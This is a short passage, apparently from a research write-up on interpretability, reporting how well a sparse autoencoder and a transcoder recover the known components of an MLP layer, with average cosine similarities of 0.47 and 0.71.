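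Models with known parts are also useful for testing other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one of their MLP layers, giving it the correct number of latents and of active latents. The true output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with their closest matches in the autoencoder. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. Both methods therefore recovered the layer's real parts only approximately, even though each output was the kind of sparse sum they are designed to find.
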